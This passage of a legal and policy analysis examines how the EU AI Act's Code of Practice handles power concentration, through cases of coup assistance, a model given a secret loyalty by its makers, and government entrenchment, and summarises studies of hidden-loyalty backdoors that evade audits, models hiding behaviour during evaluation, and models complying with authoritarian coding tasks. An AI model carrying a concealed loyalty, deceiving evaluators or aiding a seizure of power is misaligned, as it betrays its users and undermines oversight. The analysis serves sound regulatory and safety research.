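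The neighbouring examples also count against a narrow meaning. "Economic security" and "democratic processes" are listed separately, so concentration of power would largely repeat one of them if it meant only damage to the economy or only interference with elections. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) quotes the March draft's list, which already mentioned democratic processes. The drafters still added concentration of power, presumably because they thought it covered something further, though they did not explain what.

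The phrase is better read as covering both political and market power, with market power relevant to the extent that it could lead to one of the five types of harm. A purely commercial meaning fits the chapter's purpose badly, because the most severe harms are political and EU competition law, which already deals with dominant firms, is among the other Union laws that the Code's recitals acknowledge as complementing it. Market power should still be included because, in Case C, a supplier's commercial position gives it a hold over the government.

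Nothing in the phrase excludes the company itself as the one that gains power, and another part of the chapter suggests that the drafters were willing to see a company's leaders as a possible danger. The glossary defines "insider threats", which signatories' security measures must address, as hostile operations by people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and its first example is "senior management". That definition concerns the security of the model, so it does not settle what Appendix 1.1 means, but it makes it harder to argue that the drafters assumed the provider's leadership is trustworthy.

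The AI Office could remove much of this doubt with a paragraph of guidance, since signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any guidance it issues. Without that guidance, a signatory that chose the narrow meaning would have a weak but not absurd argument.

### What the four specified risks already catch

Every signatory has to consider some of the danger in the three cases, however it reads Appendix 1.1, because that danger falls under one of the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4. Those risks cover several of the tools that someone might use to take power, but none of them is about who ends up holding it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes the four as largely traditional concerns of AI safety, which helps explain this pattern.

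#### Case A: coup assistance

The entry on cyber offence covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical systems. The signatory should therefore already be assessing whether its model has the capabilities the plotters would need to bring down the mobile network or break into the army's command system. The entry on harmful manipulation covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers". This would include a campaign to persuade the public that an election was stolen, and probably also messages designed to deceive the chief of the general staff. The CBRN entry matters only if the plotters threaten to use such a weapon.

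This leaves most of the planning, such as deciding which units to approach and in what order, whom to arrest first, which buildings to hold, and how to make the new government look lawful. Hardly any of this involves using the model to hack or deceive anyone; the plotters want accurate, well-organised advice from it.

The appendix's conditions on scale leave further gaps. A coup might need only a single quiet intrusion into one ministry, which a signatory could regard as too small for the cyber entry. A few battalion commanders might join because of a sincere promise of promotion, which is not manipulation as the appendix describes it. A signatory could thus thoroughly assess cyber offence and manipulation and still not know how much its model would improve a plan for a coup, because only the open-ended step in the Code would lead it to consider that question.

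#### Case B: hidden loyalty

The model in Case B, which has a secret allegiance, does not clearly fit under loss of control. The appendix describes that risk as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but this model reliably does what the company's leaders trained it to do. Loss of control may seem the obvious category because the appendix names deception and power-seeking among its possible origins, but the model is not seeking power for itself.

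A lawyer could try to stretch the entry by arguing that the humans it refers to include the ministry that bought the model, which cannot reliably direct it even if the leaders can. The argument has some force, but it would turn any hidden instruction from a supplier into a loss of control. The other origins in the entry, such as self-replication and self-improvement, also suggest that the drafters had in mind a model that escapes people's control altogether. The entry would fit more easily if the loyalty became so deeply embedded over several generations of models that the leaders themselves could no longer remove it.

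Work on loss of control might still uncover a hidden loyalty by accident. Signatories have to consider deception, which the glossary defines to include a model detecting that it is being evaluated and deliberately under-performing. A model that hides its loyalty during tests might behave similarly. But an evaluator looking for a model with its own aims may not test the situations that would reveal a planted loyalty, such as a request whose honest answer would damage the company's chief executive.

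Harmful manipulation fits part of the case well. If the model slants its advice to ministers, it deceives high-stakes decision-makers, and the entry mentions people who "cannot reasonably detect such influence". Companies' assessments of this risk are likely to be weak, because testing how strongly a model can change people's minds does not show on whose behalf it would do so. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce has discussed how to identify scenarios for this risk, and those scenarios could include a model that deceives on its maker's behalf. Even then, manipulation would not cover a model that passes a ministry's confidential papers to the company while giving the ministry good advice.

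So only the open-ended step leads a signatory to ask directly whose interests its model might secretly serve. Reviewing training data for tampering, one of the methods in Measure 3.1, could produce evidence at this early stage. The review works best against an outsider or a rogue employee, because leaders who planted a secret loyalty themselves can also decide who carries out the review and which data the reviewers see.

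#### Case C: entrenchment

The specified risks cover very little of this case. If a government used the model for mass deception, that would count as harmful manipulation. But automating a ministry with systems that defer to the leadership is not a cyber-attack, nor is it a loss of control, since the systems are working as their owners intended. The same is true of using the model to extend surveillance under a valid statute or to search a constitution for loopholes.

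A signatory might identify parts of Case C through other examples in Appendix 1.1. Surveillance affects privacy, dependence on one supplier affects economic security, and the search for loopholes may threaten democratic processes. If the signatory considers these separately, each may look modest and lawful. The danger in this case lies entirely in their combined effect, and the entry on concentration of power gives the signatory a reason to consider them together.

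#### Whether the overlap is an excuse

A signatory cannot rely only on its work on cyber offence and manipulation to cover power concentration, because Measure 2.1 requires signatories to identify the risks that come out of the open-ended process as well as the four specified risks. Overlap can reduce the work, since the Code does not require signatories to duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. In Case A, a signatory could refer to its cyber evaluations for the attack on the mobile network, but it would need a separate entry for the planning.

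### What a signatory owes at this stage

In practice, a signatory whose model is among the most capable would struggle to justify leaving power concentration off its list. The case for inclusion is clearest for coup assistance, because a model that can plan complex projects could plausibly help plan a coup. Whether it would help enough to matter is a question for the risk analysis. For hidden loyalties, a signatory can point to its controls on training, but those controls mostly affect how likely the risk is and do not rule out that it could stem from the model. Entrenchment is the easiest to omit because the signatory has so little evidence about it, but the recital on precaution is meant for risks with poor data, and it calls for signatories to consider where adoption is heading.

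The Code does not prescribe a form for the list or a length for each entry. A signatory may write one entry for all forms of power concentration or a separate one for each scenario, and it chooses how far to search and whom to consult. An entry that reads only "concentration of power" might technically satisfy the measure, but it would give the signatory almost nothing to analyse in the next step. A useful entry would at least state who might gain power, over what, and how the model could contribute.

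Providers have similar freedom with other risks. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate biological risks, even though these fall under a specified risk and have a much longer record of testing. With power concentration, a signatory also has discretion over how to define the risk.

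A provider that leaves the risk out should be able to explain why. Measure 10.1 has signatories keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, so that they can show the AI Office on request that they followed the Code. Dropping a risk that the appendix mentions by name is surely one of those decisions. Signatories don't have to keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks.

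A provider that has not signed the Code has only the general duty in Article 55 and no appendix to work through, which makes power concentration easier to overlook. But according to GovAI, the Code informs how the Commission judges other ways of complying. A non-signatory should therefore expect the Commission to compare its search for risks with the Code's, which includes concentration of power among its examples.

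## Deciding which listed risks count as systemic

A signatory that has put power concentration on its list must then decide whether the risk is systemic. Under point (1)(b) of Measure 2.1, it analyses "relevant characteristics" of every listed risk, such as the risk's nature and sources. Under point (1)(c), it uses that analysis to identify "the systemic risks stemming from the model". It then carries out a full assessment of only the risks it has identified as systemic.

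The Code of Practice states that signatories "will identify" these risks, so a signatory that concludes that power concentration is systemic must identify it. Signatories can use judgement in reaching that conclusion, guided by two appendices. Appendix 1.2 describes what makes a risk systemic, and Appendix 1.3 lists features of a model and its surroundings that could give rise to such a risk.

### The legal definition and the three essential characteristics

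The main tests come from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the European Union's AI Act. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(64), a capability is high-impact if it equals or surpasses what the most advanced models have shown. The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either "due to their reach" or "due to" harm, already real or reasonably foreseeable, to any of five interests: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Finally, it must be a risk "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain".

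Appendix 1.2.1 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, turns this definition into three "essential characteristics". The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the Union market, and that impact can propagate at scale across the value chain. The market test omits the five interests, so someone who read only the appendix might take it for a purely economic test. In the Act, the words about propagation could refer to the risk or to its effects, but the appendix applies them to the impact. Each characteristic refers back to Article 3(65), and under the Code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail in a conflict.

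A risk presumably needs all three to count as systemic. Appendix 1.2 says only that its considerations "inform" identification, but a signatory can hardly call a risk systemic if it lacks part of the legal definition. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* also divides the definition into three elements, and argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for a risk to be systemic.

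### Specific to high-impact capabilities

A risk can be "specific" even if the harm has other causes, as long as frontier capabilities make enough of a difference to it. If "specific" covered only risks that exist because of the most advanced models, it would exclude chemical weapons and hacking. Yet the drafters put both on the list of specified risks in Appendix 1.4, and they state there that they drew up the list considering the nature of systemic risks in Appendix 1.2. So the fact that coups predate computers does not by itself exclude help with a coup.

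The Code does not set a threshold, but the entries on CBRN and cyber offence both refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, or significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. Signatories are not obliged to use this standard for other risks, but it is the best one available.

"Specific" most plausibly means that a substantial part of the danger has to come from abilities that less advanced models lack. It is probably not enough that a risk grows as models improve. The Code lists that separately, as a characteristic that only contributes to a risk being systemic, and the separate listing would be pointless if "specific" meant nothing more.

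#### The chairs and the legislators

The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the safety chapter call this condition the "core component" of the Act's definition in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. It is their basis for asking the Commission to confine the systemic-risk obligations to frontier risks.

They were mostly worried about how many models the rules would cover. They had drafted the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow these rules, but some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years. Confining the obligations to frontier risks was one of several ways they proposed to keep the less advanced models out. The statement is therefore better evidence of which models they had in mind than of which harms. The legislators who wrote to the Commission in March 2025 took the wider view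 that the capability condition applies to models and not to individual risks.

Appendix 1.2.1 holds signatories to something close to the chairs' view, because it applies the capability condition to each risk. That condition could decide whether discrimination counts as systemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* gives discrimination as an example of a harm that could destabilise institutions and still fall outside the definition. The condition would probably exclude only the more ordinary kinds of help with concentrating power.

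In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change over time. A danger could therefore be specific to the most capable models this year and stop being so once ordinary models catch up, even though far more people could then bring it about. A signatory might one day argue that any model can help plan a coup, so the risk is not specific to the most capable models. The usual answer would be that the signatory's newest model helps more, but that answer fails if, beyond some level of skill, further improvement makes no difference to the plotters.

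#### Does help with a coup need a frontier model?

An older chatbot or a library can explain how earlier coups worked, list the buildings that matter in a coup, and improve the wording of a broadcast. A signatory that looked only at these tasks could fairly conclude that its model added nothing.

Other tasks are much harder. The plotters need to order dozens of interdependent steps, revise the plan when a commander backs out, and judge from scattered reports who is likely to resist. They would normally need a staff for this, any of whom might talk. A model that could do this work would let a smaller and more secretive group attempt a coup, lowering the barrier to entry in much the same sense as in the CBRN entry. So the help that would matter most probably needs frontier capability. This argument is weaker because it rests on what such planning would involve, not on a test of how well any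 model does it.

The danger of the hidden loyalty in Case B arguably depends on frontier abilities. A secret loyalty becomes dangerous when ministries trust the model with serious work, and when the model can recognise a test and judge when serving its makers would go unnoticed. A crude hidden trigger in a weak model would do little harm. A signatory could object that concealing an aim is not a frontier ability, since researchers built sleeper agents using models well behind today's best. That objection seems weaker because it addresses only the technique for planting the loyalty, not the whole risk.

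Entrenchment, in Case C, is the hardest risk to fit to this characteristic. Governments used much older software to extend surveillance, and came to depend on single suppliers for it. Some of the tools they would use, such as face recognition, are not general-purpose models. The argument is much stronger where AI replaces officials who could have refused an improper order, since earlier software could not do their jobs. A signatory that analysed the parts of Case C separately would probably find that this part is specific to the frontier and that most of the others are not.

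*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* objects to the way the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most advanced models. Decades of research on finance trace such risk to the interaction of many parts. The paper proposes four levels at which systemic risk from AI can arise, and the last, AI built into government, law enforcement and finance, describes Case C well. But this is a criticism of the law and would not help a regulator who had to apply it.

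### Significant impact on the Union market

A provider's easiest objection is that a seizure of power is a political event rather than an effect on the market. The wording of Article 3(65) gives this some support, because both phrases that begin with "due to" depend on the words "significant impact on the Union market". Harm to public security therefore seems to count only as a way of affecting the market. According to Chair AI Regulation's summary of his paper, Karathanasis finds two possible interpretations of the definition, with different difficulties about where the risk comes from and how far it affects the internal market. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes the same element as significance "along some dimension", such as fundamental rights or society as a whole, which leaves the market almost no role.

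If the coup happened in a member state, it would hardly matter who was right, because the single market relies on national courts and authorities to apply common rules. A junta that ignored those rules would quickly disrupt trade, investment and free movement.

#### Does a seizure of power outside the EU count?

The risk of a power seizure outside the EU counts as systemic only through its effects inside the EU. Article 1 of the AI Act aims to protect people against "the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union", and the duty in Article 55 covers systemic risks "at Union level". A seizure of power in the United States would easily qualify, because the EU depends on it so closely for trade and defence. A coup in a small, distant country that trades little with Europe probably would not, however terrible it was for the people living there. The provider's location does not affect this. The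 European Commission notes that the Act binds providers of models on the EU market wherever they are established, but that rule only determines which companies the Act covers.

This limit helps a signatory less than it might seem to, because the signatory is assessing a model, not a particular plot. If the model can help officers stage a coup in one country, it can help officers do so in another, and it is on sale in the EU. The signatory could still argue that recent successful coups took place outside the EU and that one in a member state is very unlikely. That may be right, but the three essential characteristics do not mention probability. The closest wording in the Act's definition is "reasonably foreseeable", and an unlikely event can be foreseeable.

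The Act excludes military and national-security systems, so a signatory may leave systems built specifically for an army out of its analysis, but it may not leave out a commercial model that soldiers also use.

Case B can satisfy a literal reading of the market test. If companies across Europe used a model that passed their confidential bids to its maker, the harm to competition would be obvious and would grow with the model's reach. A planted loyalty might also be too trivial to affect anyone outside the company, for example if the model only flattered the chief executive. But a signatory would have to consider what a planted loyalty could plausibly do, and the worse possibilities are serious enough to meet the test.

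Entrenchment is hard to classify because its effects on the market may come later. The definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable effects, so a signatory doesn't need to wait until a government has become impossible to remove. This matters because a provider could point out that trade within the EU has continued through years of disputes over judicial independence in some member states, and that no single software purchase by a ministry affects the market significantly. The case for treating entrenchment as systemic is easier to make when a firm is gaining power, since a supplier that ministries cannot leave already affects the market.

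### Propagation at scale across the value chain

Article 3 does not define "value chain". The phrase presumably covers a model's developer, the companies that build the model into products and the people who use those products. Under point (68), a company that builds its own model into its own system also counts as a "downstream provider", so part of the chain can lie within one firm.

Case A can meet this test because the ability to help with a coup spreads, even though the coup itself happens once, in one place. Every product built on the model may offer that help to any customer who wants it. The specified risks support this answer. A chemical attack by one group also happens in one place and does not spread by itself the way a disease does, but the drafters included chemical weapons in a list they drew up with these same characteristics in mind. They also treat it as a sign of systemic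 risk that a small number of actors or events can cause disproportionate harm, which would make little sense if propagation required many separate events.

Case B meets the condition most clearly if the company sells the model, because every copy then has the loyalty, as does every product built on the model, unless a customer's further training happens to remove it.

#### What if the model never leaves the company?

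If the leaders in Case B keep the model for internal use, it is unclear whether the Act applies at all. Pistillo (2025) sets out both sides in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. Two parts of the Act suggest that it does not apply. Article 2 covers providers who place general-purpose models on the market, but it mentions "putting into service", which can include a provider's own use, only for AI systems. The Act also excludes research models and prototypes from its definition of a general-purpose model.

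However, "making available on the market" includes supplying a model free of charge for use in a commercial activity, which might include a company's own business. Pistillo prefers an argument based on Recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Companies normally do this even for internal use, because a model needs tools and permissions before it can do much. But the recital also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential for serving third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. The Act separately exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research.

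The European Commission takes a similar position in its guidelines, which are not binding but which it will follow in enforcement. A model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for a product or service, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A disloyal model that screens job applicants in the EU would therefore be covered, but one that only gives the company's leaders political advice might not be.

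Even if the Act applies, the impact must still be able to propagate. A model that only advises a few executives has no obvious value chain, whatever they do with the advice. If the company also uses it to train, test or supervise the models it sells, the loyalty could pass into those models and reach the company's customers. Pistillo notes that Recital 110 mentions risks from models training other models. So a hidden loyalty in a model used only in-house can propagate, but probably only through later models.

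This is a realistic possibility, at least for internal use. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that in early 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its main training run and expects the assessment to continue throughout, so a provider that plans to release a model should be assessing it even while only its own staff can use it. It remains unclear whether providers must also assess models they never intend to release.

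Entrenchment may spread through many products even within one government, which may use hundreds built on the same model, bought from several contractors for different ministries. Other governments may buy the same products. This answers a signatory who objects that one government is one customer. If the supplier is the one who gains power, the danger comes from this spread. Case C is therefore stronger on propagation than on specificity.

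### The contributing characteristics

Appendix 1.2.2 lists six further characteristics. The risk may increase with the model's capabilities or emerge at the frontier; increase with the model's reach; materialise rapidly; trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions; be difficult or impossible to reverse; or have an asymmetric impact, in which a few actors or events can cause disproportionate harm. A risk does not need to have all six.

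Power concentration fits the criterion of irreversibility unusually well. People normally undo an abuse of power through courts, elections, the press or officials' refusal to cooperate, and a group that has seized the state controls or can obstruct all of these. Refusal will also achieve less if AI has replaced many of the officials. Case C involves entrenchment, which means being hard to remove. The appendix describes a risk that is hard to reverse "once materialised", so the relevant case is a coup that succeeds, even though many coups collapse within days. It is less certain that a hidden loyalty would be hard to reverse. Customers who discovered one could replace the model, and the damage would last only if the leaders had already gained power that did not depend on the model.

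The asymmetry is also large. A handful of officers could carry out Case A, and Case B might take one chief executive and a few engineers, or no engineers if AI systems did the training. Entrenchment needs more people to go along with it, though the few at the top gain most of the power.

The cases differ more in speed. A coup can be over in a night, and a disloyal model might start acting in thousands of places at once, but entrenchment takes years. All three could trigger other systemic risks, since whoever controlled the state could order a provider to remove its safeguards against cyber-attacks or weapons development.

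None of the six fully captures what is wrong in Case C. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* suggests judging systemic risks partly by "collective harms", which exceed the sum of the harms to individuals. A population that can no longer remove its government has suffered a harm of this kind, even if each person's daily life has barely changed. Point (1)(b) introduces nature and sources with "such as", so a signatory may also consider collective harm, but it does not need to.

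### Where the risk could come from

Appendix 1.3 gives a non-exhaustive list of possible sources of systemic risk, covering what a model can do, how it tends to behave, and the circumstances in which people use it. Several entries fit power concentration closely, although none mentions it.

The capability most relevant to coup assistance is "long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising", together with tool use and autonomous operation. The list also includes the danger that someone removes a model's guardrails, and the balance between attackers and defenders. A provider can sometimes cite this balance in its favour, since a government may be able to use the same model to detect a plot.

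The entry on "lawlessness" defines it as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or to the legally protected interests of those affected. An officer ordered to arrest the members of parliament has a duty to refuse. A model that planned or carried out the arrests without regard to that duty would be lawless under this definition. This is close to Forethought's worry about an AI workforce that obeys whoever is in charge. A signatory can test whether its model treats a plainly illegal order differently from a lawful one.

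Case B involves other sources, such as a model's ability to recognise evaluations and evade human oversight, and its lack of explainability. The entry on misalignment "with human intent" fits this case badly, because the model is doing what some humans intended. Case C depends mostly on circumstances: scalability, the number of business users, the level of human oversight and the society's vulnerability. It involves little or no lawlessness, since each step has a legal basis.

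Exclusive access, one of Forethought's three routes to power, is not listed separately. It could come under "release and distribution strategies", but only if a signatory regards a decision *not* to distribute a model as a source of risk.

Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's use, and *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the sentence in Recital 110 that names "conditions of misuse" among the influences on systemic risk. A provider might still argue that a coup stems from the plotters and not from the model, but that reasoning can't be right in general, because it would also exclude chemical attacks, for which terrorists are equally responsible.

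The same words raise a different problem for Case B. Any provider, honest or dishonest, will say that its model has no hidden loyalty, so no such risk stems from it. An honest provider can be confident of this only if it would have noticed a loyalty that someone else had planted. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and some probability remains as long as the provider is unsure.

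### How the three cases come out

The table assumes a model at or near the frontier that the provider sells in the EU, unless it states otherwise.

| | Case A: coup assistance | Case B: hidden loyalty | Case C: entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Probably, for complex planning; no, for general advice | Probably, if the model can hide the loyalty and does important work | Doubtful, except where AI replaces officials |
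| Significant impact on the Union market | Yes, in a member state or a major partner; probably not in a distant country | Yes, if many organisations rely on the model | Likely in the long run, but hard to say when |
| Propagation at scale | Probably, because the ability to help spreads with the model | Yes, if sold; if used only in-house, mainly through later models | Probably, if many public bodies use the model |
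| Main contributing characteristics | Fast, hard to reverse, asymmetric | Grows with reach, asymmetric | Hard to reverse, grows with reach |
| Main sources | Long-horizon planning, lawlessness, removal of guardrails | Awareness of evaluation, evasion of oversight, lack of explainability | Scalability, number of users, weak oversight |
| Is it systemic? | Probably | Probably, if sold; uncertain if used only in-house | A provider could defend either answer |

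### What the provider decides for itself

The verdicts in the table involve a lot of judgement, and another careful reader could reach different verdicts on several risks. The Code gives signatories little help in settling such disagreements. It sets no threshold of probability, as a percentage or in words, above which a risk counts as systemic. Signatories formally estimate probability and severity only in the next stage, for risks they have already identified. A signatory therefore has to decide whether entrenchment is foreseeable enough before making the estimates that might help it decide.

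The Code also gives no rule for weighing the characteristics against each other. A risk might be irreversible and highly asymmetric but not clearly specific to frontier capabilities. The word "essential" suggests that the first two characteristics cannot make up for doubt about the third. But they might still influence how broadly a signatory interprets "specific", since the Code's recital on interpretation refers to the severity of harm in cases of doubt.

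The signatory also chooses how to divide up the risk, which could decide which cases receive a full assessment. If power concentration is listed as a single risk, Case A might be strong enough to bring Case C into the full assessment, whereas Case C could be excluded if it were listed separately. A company that wanted to avoid identifying any systemic risk could divide the subject into surveillance, dependence on suppliers, automation of ministries and advice to plotters, and find each one too small or too ordinary. Measure 2.1 does not expressly forbid this, although it would be hard to reconcile with the aim of assessing systemic risks.

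A signatory should not argue at this stage that a risk isn't systemic because its model already refuses to help with coups. When a provider claims that its whole model presents no systemic risk, the European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for an exemption, because the underlying risks remain and the provider must keep assessing them. That position concerns the classification of models, but the same reasoning applies to a single risk. Under the Code, safeguards matter later, when the signatory decides whether an identified risk is acceptable.

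#### The precautionary recital

The Code deals with poor evidence mainly through its recital on the precautionary principle. In EU law generally, this principle lets authorities act against a danger before they are certain how serious it is, though not on pure conjecture. In the Code, signatories recognise its importance "particularly" for systemic risks that they cannot yet assess completely because scientific data are missing or weak. The second part of the recital covers extrapolating adoption and research trends when identifying systemic risks.

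The first part is somewhat circular, because it concerns risks that are already systemic when the signatory is still trying to find out whether they are. But the second part expressly applies to identification, and it would have no purpose if it did not cover risks not yet known to be systemic.

For Cases B and C, the important trend is adoption, because a hidden loyalty or a supplier's leverage has more effect as more ministries rely on the model. For Case A, it is capability. Pistillo cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A conspiracy, like a long software task, requires sticking to a long plan. A signatory cannot dismiss all such progress as a matter for future models, because the European Commission treats a provider's further development of a model after its main training run as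 part of the same model's lifecycle.

The recital sets out what a signatory should take into account, but it does not create a presumption that an uncertain risk is systemic. A signatory that extrapolated carefully and still found entrenchment too remote would have followed it. On the chairs' view, a signatory can rely on caution when evidence that a risk is specific to frontier AI is missing, but not when the evidence shows that ordinary software poses the same danger.

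#### When the provider gets it wrong

Under Measure 2.1, signatories will identify "the systemic risks obtained through the following process", so the commitment is largely procedural. A signatory that analysed coup assistance honestly and competently has probably kept its commitment, even if it wrongly concluded that the risk was not systemic. A signatory breaks the commitment if it skips the analysis or applies a test that the appendices do not support.

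The duty in Article 55, by contrast, depends on whether the risk actually meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. The provider judges this first, but the Commission need not defer to its judgment and may apply the definition differently. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A signatory that excludes power concentration after a sound analysis can therefore defend its decision under the Code, but still risks being wrong about the law.

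## What a provider must do once it has identified the risk

A signatory that identifies power concentration as a systemic risk must take it through the rest of the assessment cycle, almost exactly as it does with biological weapons. The only formal difference in how the Code treats risks outside the specified four is in the criteria for deciding what is acceptable. In practice the treatment differs more, because researchers have only recently begun to test whether AI models help people take power.

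### Scenarios and background research

Under Measure 2.2, the signatory develops "appropriate" scenarios for each identified risk, and decides how many to develop and in how much detail.

The choice of scenario affects how demanding the later tests are, because Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to at least match the skills of the people who misuse the model in the scenario. If the plotters in Case A are three amateurs with a chatbot subscription, a few days of clever prompting may be enough, but if they include a colonel who can call on military programmers, the evaluators should also try retraining the model to remove its refusals. A signatory can therefore make its later work easier by writing only modest scenarios, and little in the Code prevents this apart from the word "appropriate".

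The signatory also gathers background information under Measure 3.1. For coup assistance, records of past coups could show how many people the plotters needed and how often someone exposed them. Officers and historians could explain which parts of planning a coup are hard. The Code also suggests consulting people whom models affect. For entrenchment, these could include civil servants, who would know which of their tasks give them a real chance to refuse an improper order. Incident records help less with hidden loyalties, where the best evidence comes from laboratory experiments.

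### What the Code expects of an evaluation

Measure 3.2 calls for "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do), the tools it has access to, and its effects. In Case A, the signatory needs to know both how much the model improves a plan for a coup and whether it agrees to help. Testing only for refusals is not enough, because plotters may find a way around them.

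Appendix 3 requires evaluations to be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. Evaluators need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and the Code suggests a doctorate or three years' relevant work as an indicator of this expertise. In a new field, it accepts experience from neighbouring ones. Hardly anyone has spent three years testing AI for help with coups, so a team of machine-learning engineers and scholars of coups would probably qualify.

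Independent external evaluators must also evaluate the model for each identified risk. A signatory can go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For power concentration, signatories may well need this exception until more people work on the subject.

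### Do models refuse to help someone take power?

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models in March 2026 on 138 scenarios based on historical authoritarian methods. It used six levels of difficulty, from a plain request to a routine coding task in software built for an authoritarian purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every plain request, while Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. But all five complied with almost all the coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for instance, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose.

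The coding results matter most for Case C, because a government that uses software to entrench itself will mostly ask for ordinary work on that software, but they also matter for Case B. Opus 4.6, for example, added logging to a system designed to give worse answers to a company's critics. A chief executive who wanted AI systems to help build a disloyal model might get the same cooperation by splitting the work into small pieces. Hall used AI models as judges and had not yet checked their scores against human ratings, so the exact percentages are provisional. Still, the contrast between plain requests and coding tasks is large enough that better scoring would probably not remove it.

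*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that covers milder requests. It gave 24 models 576 requests for help with shifting power, in settings from the workplace to government. In a third of these, the user wanted to gain power by taking it from someone else. The models refused 23.6 percent of these power grabs on average. They refused 13.8 percent when an individual would lose power and 41.3 percent when a whole society would, so refusals seem to depend on how many people would lose power.

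These figures are weak evidence about coups in particular. Martorell and colleagues left the means out of every request, so that a model could not refuse because the method was illegal or violent. Models would presumably refuse a request to plan the arrest of parliament more often. Models that refused many power-grab requests also tended to refuse many of the control requests, which shifted nobody's power, so part of the refusal rate reflects general caution. The test's design is still useful, because a signatory could vary the size of the group that loses power and see whether its own model becomes more careful.

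A high refusal rate can also be misleading. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied political requests across ten models and found that the strictest models were not the hardest to circumvent. Chinese-developed models were also more likely to refuse requests that would help people act together, even peacefully and in support of the government. A model with that tendency might refuse both to help officers plan a coup and to help citizens organise a strike against it, and an evaluation that rewarded every refusal would count both refusals in its favour.

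These tests measure how often a model agrees to help. They don't measure capability, or whether the model's help would make a coup more likely to succeed. Public collections of benchmarks don't fill this gap either. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 public benchmarks by the risks in the Code, but uses only the four specified risks as categories. A signatory that wanted to measure a model's ability to plan a coup would probably have to design the test itself.

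### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Measure 3.2 lists "model organisms" among its examples of evaluation methods. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, so they can study it and test ways of finding it. For Case B, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three small versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to secretly favour one politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

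The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 in 40 conversations without the trigger. Auditors who could only chat with the models or give them unusual prompts then tried to find it. When they did not know whom the model was loyal to, they found nothing with five standard techniques, even if they knew what triggered the loyalty. When they knew the politician's name, each technique succeeded in 0 to 17 percent of attempts on the three models.

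This gives a signatory a practical reason to write a specific scenario. In Case B the likely beneficiaries are a handful of executives, so evaluators can start with their names. Even then, they are unlikely to find a hidden loyalty. In the experiment, a monitor that read samples of the training data did better. It could pick out the planted examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though it became less precise as the share fell. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators receive relevant training data "as appropriate", and this result is a good reason to consider it appropriate when they are testing for hidden loyalties.

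In a broader experiment, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs when the agent used ordinary conversation, and in 58 percent when it had the best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts. These rates are averages across all 14 behaviours, including easily noticed ones such as flattery, so they probably overstate the chance of finding a subtle loyalty.

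The agent's success depended heavily on how the developers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all when those models had also received the more effective training against confessing. Executives who wanted to hide a loyalty could choose the training that makes it harder to detect. Tools for looking inside the model did worse overall than the best methods of prompting it.

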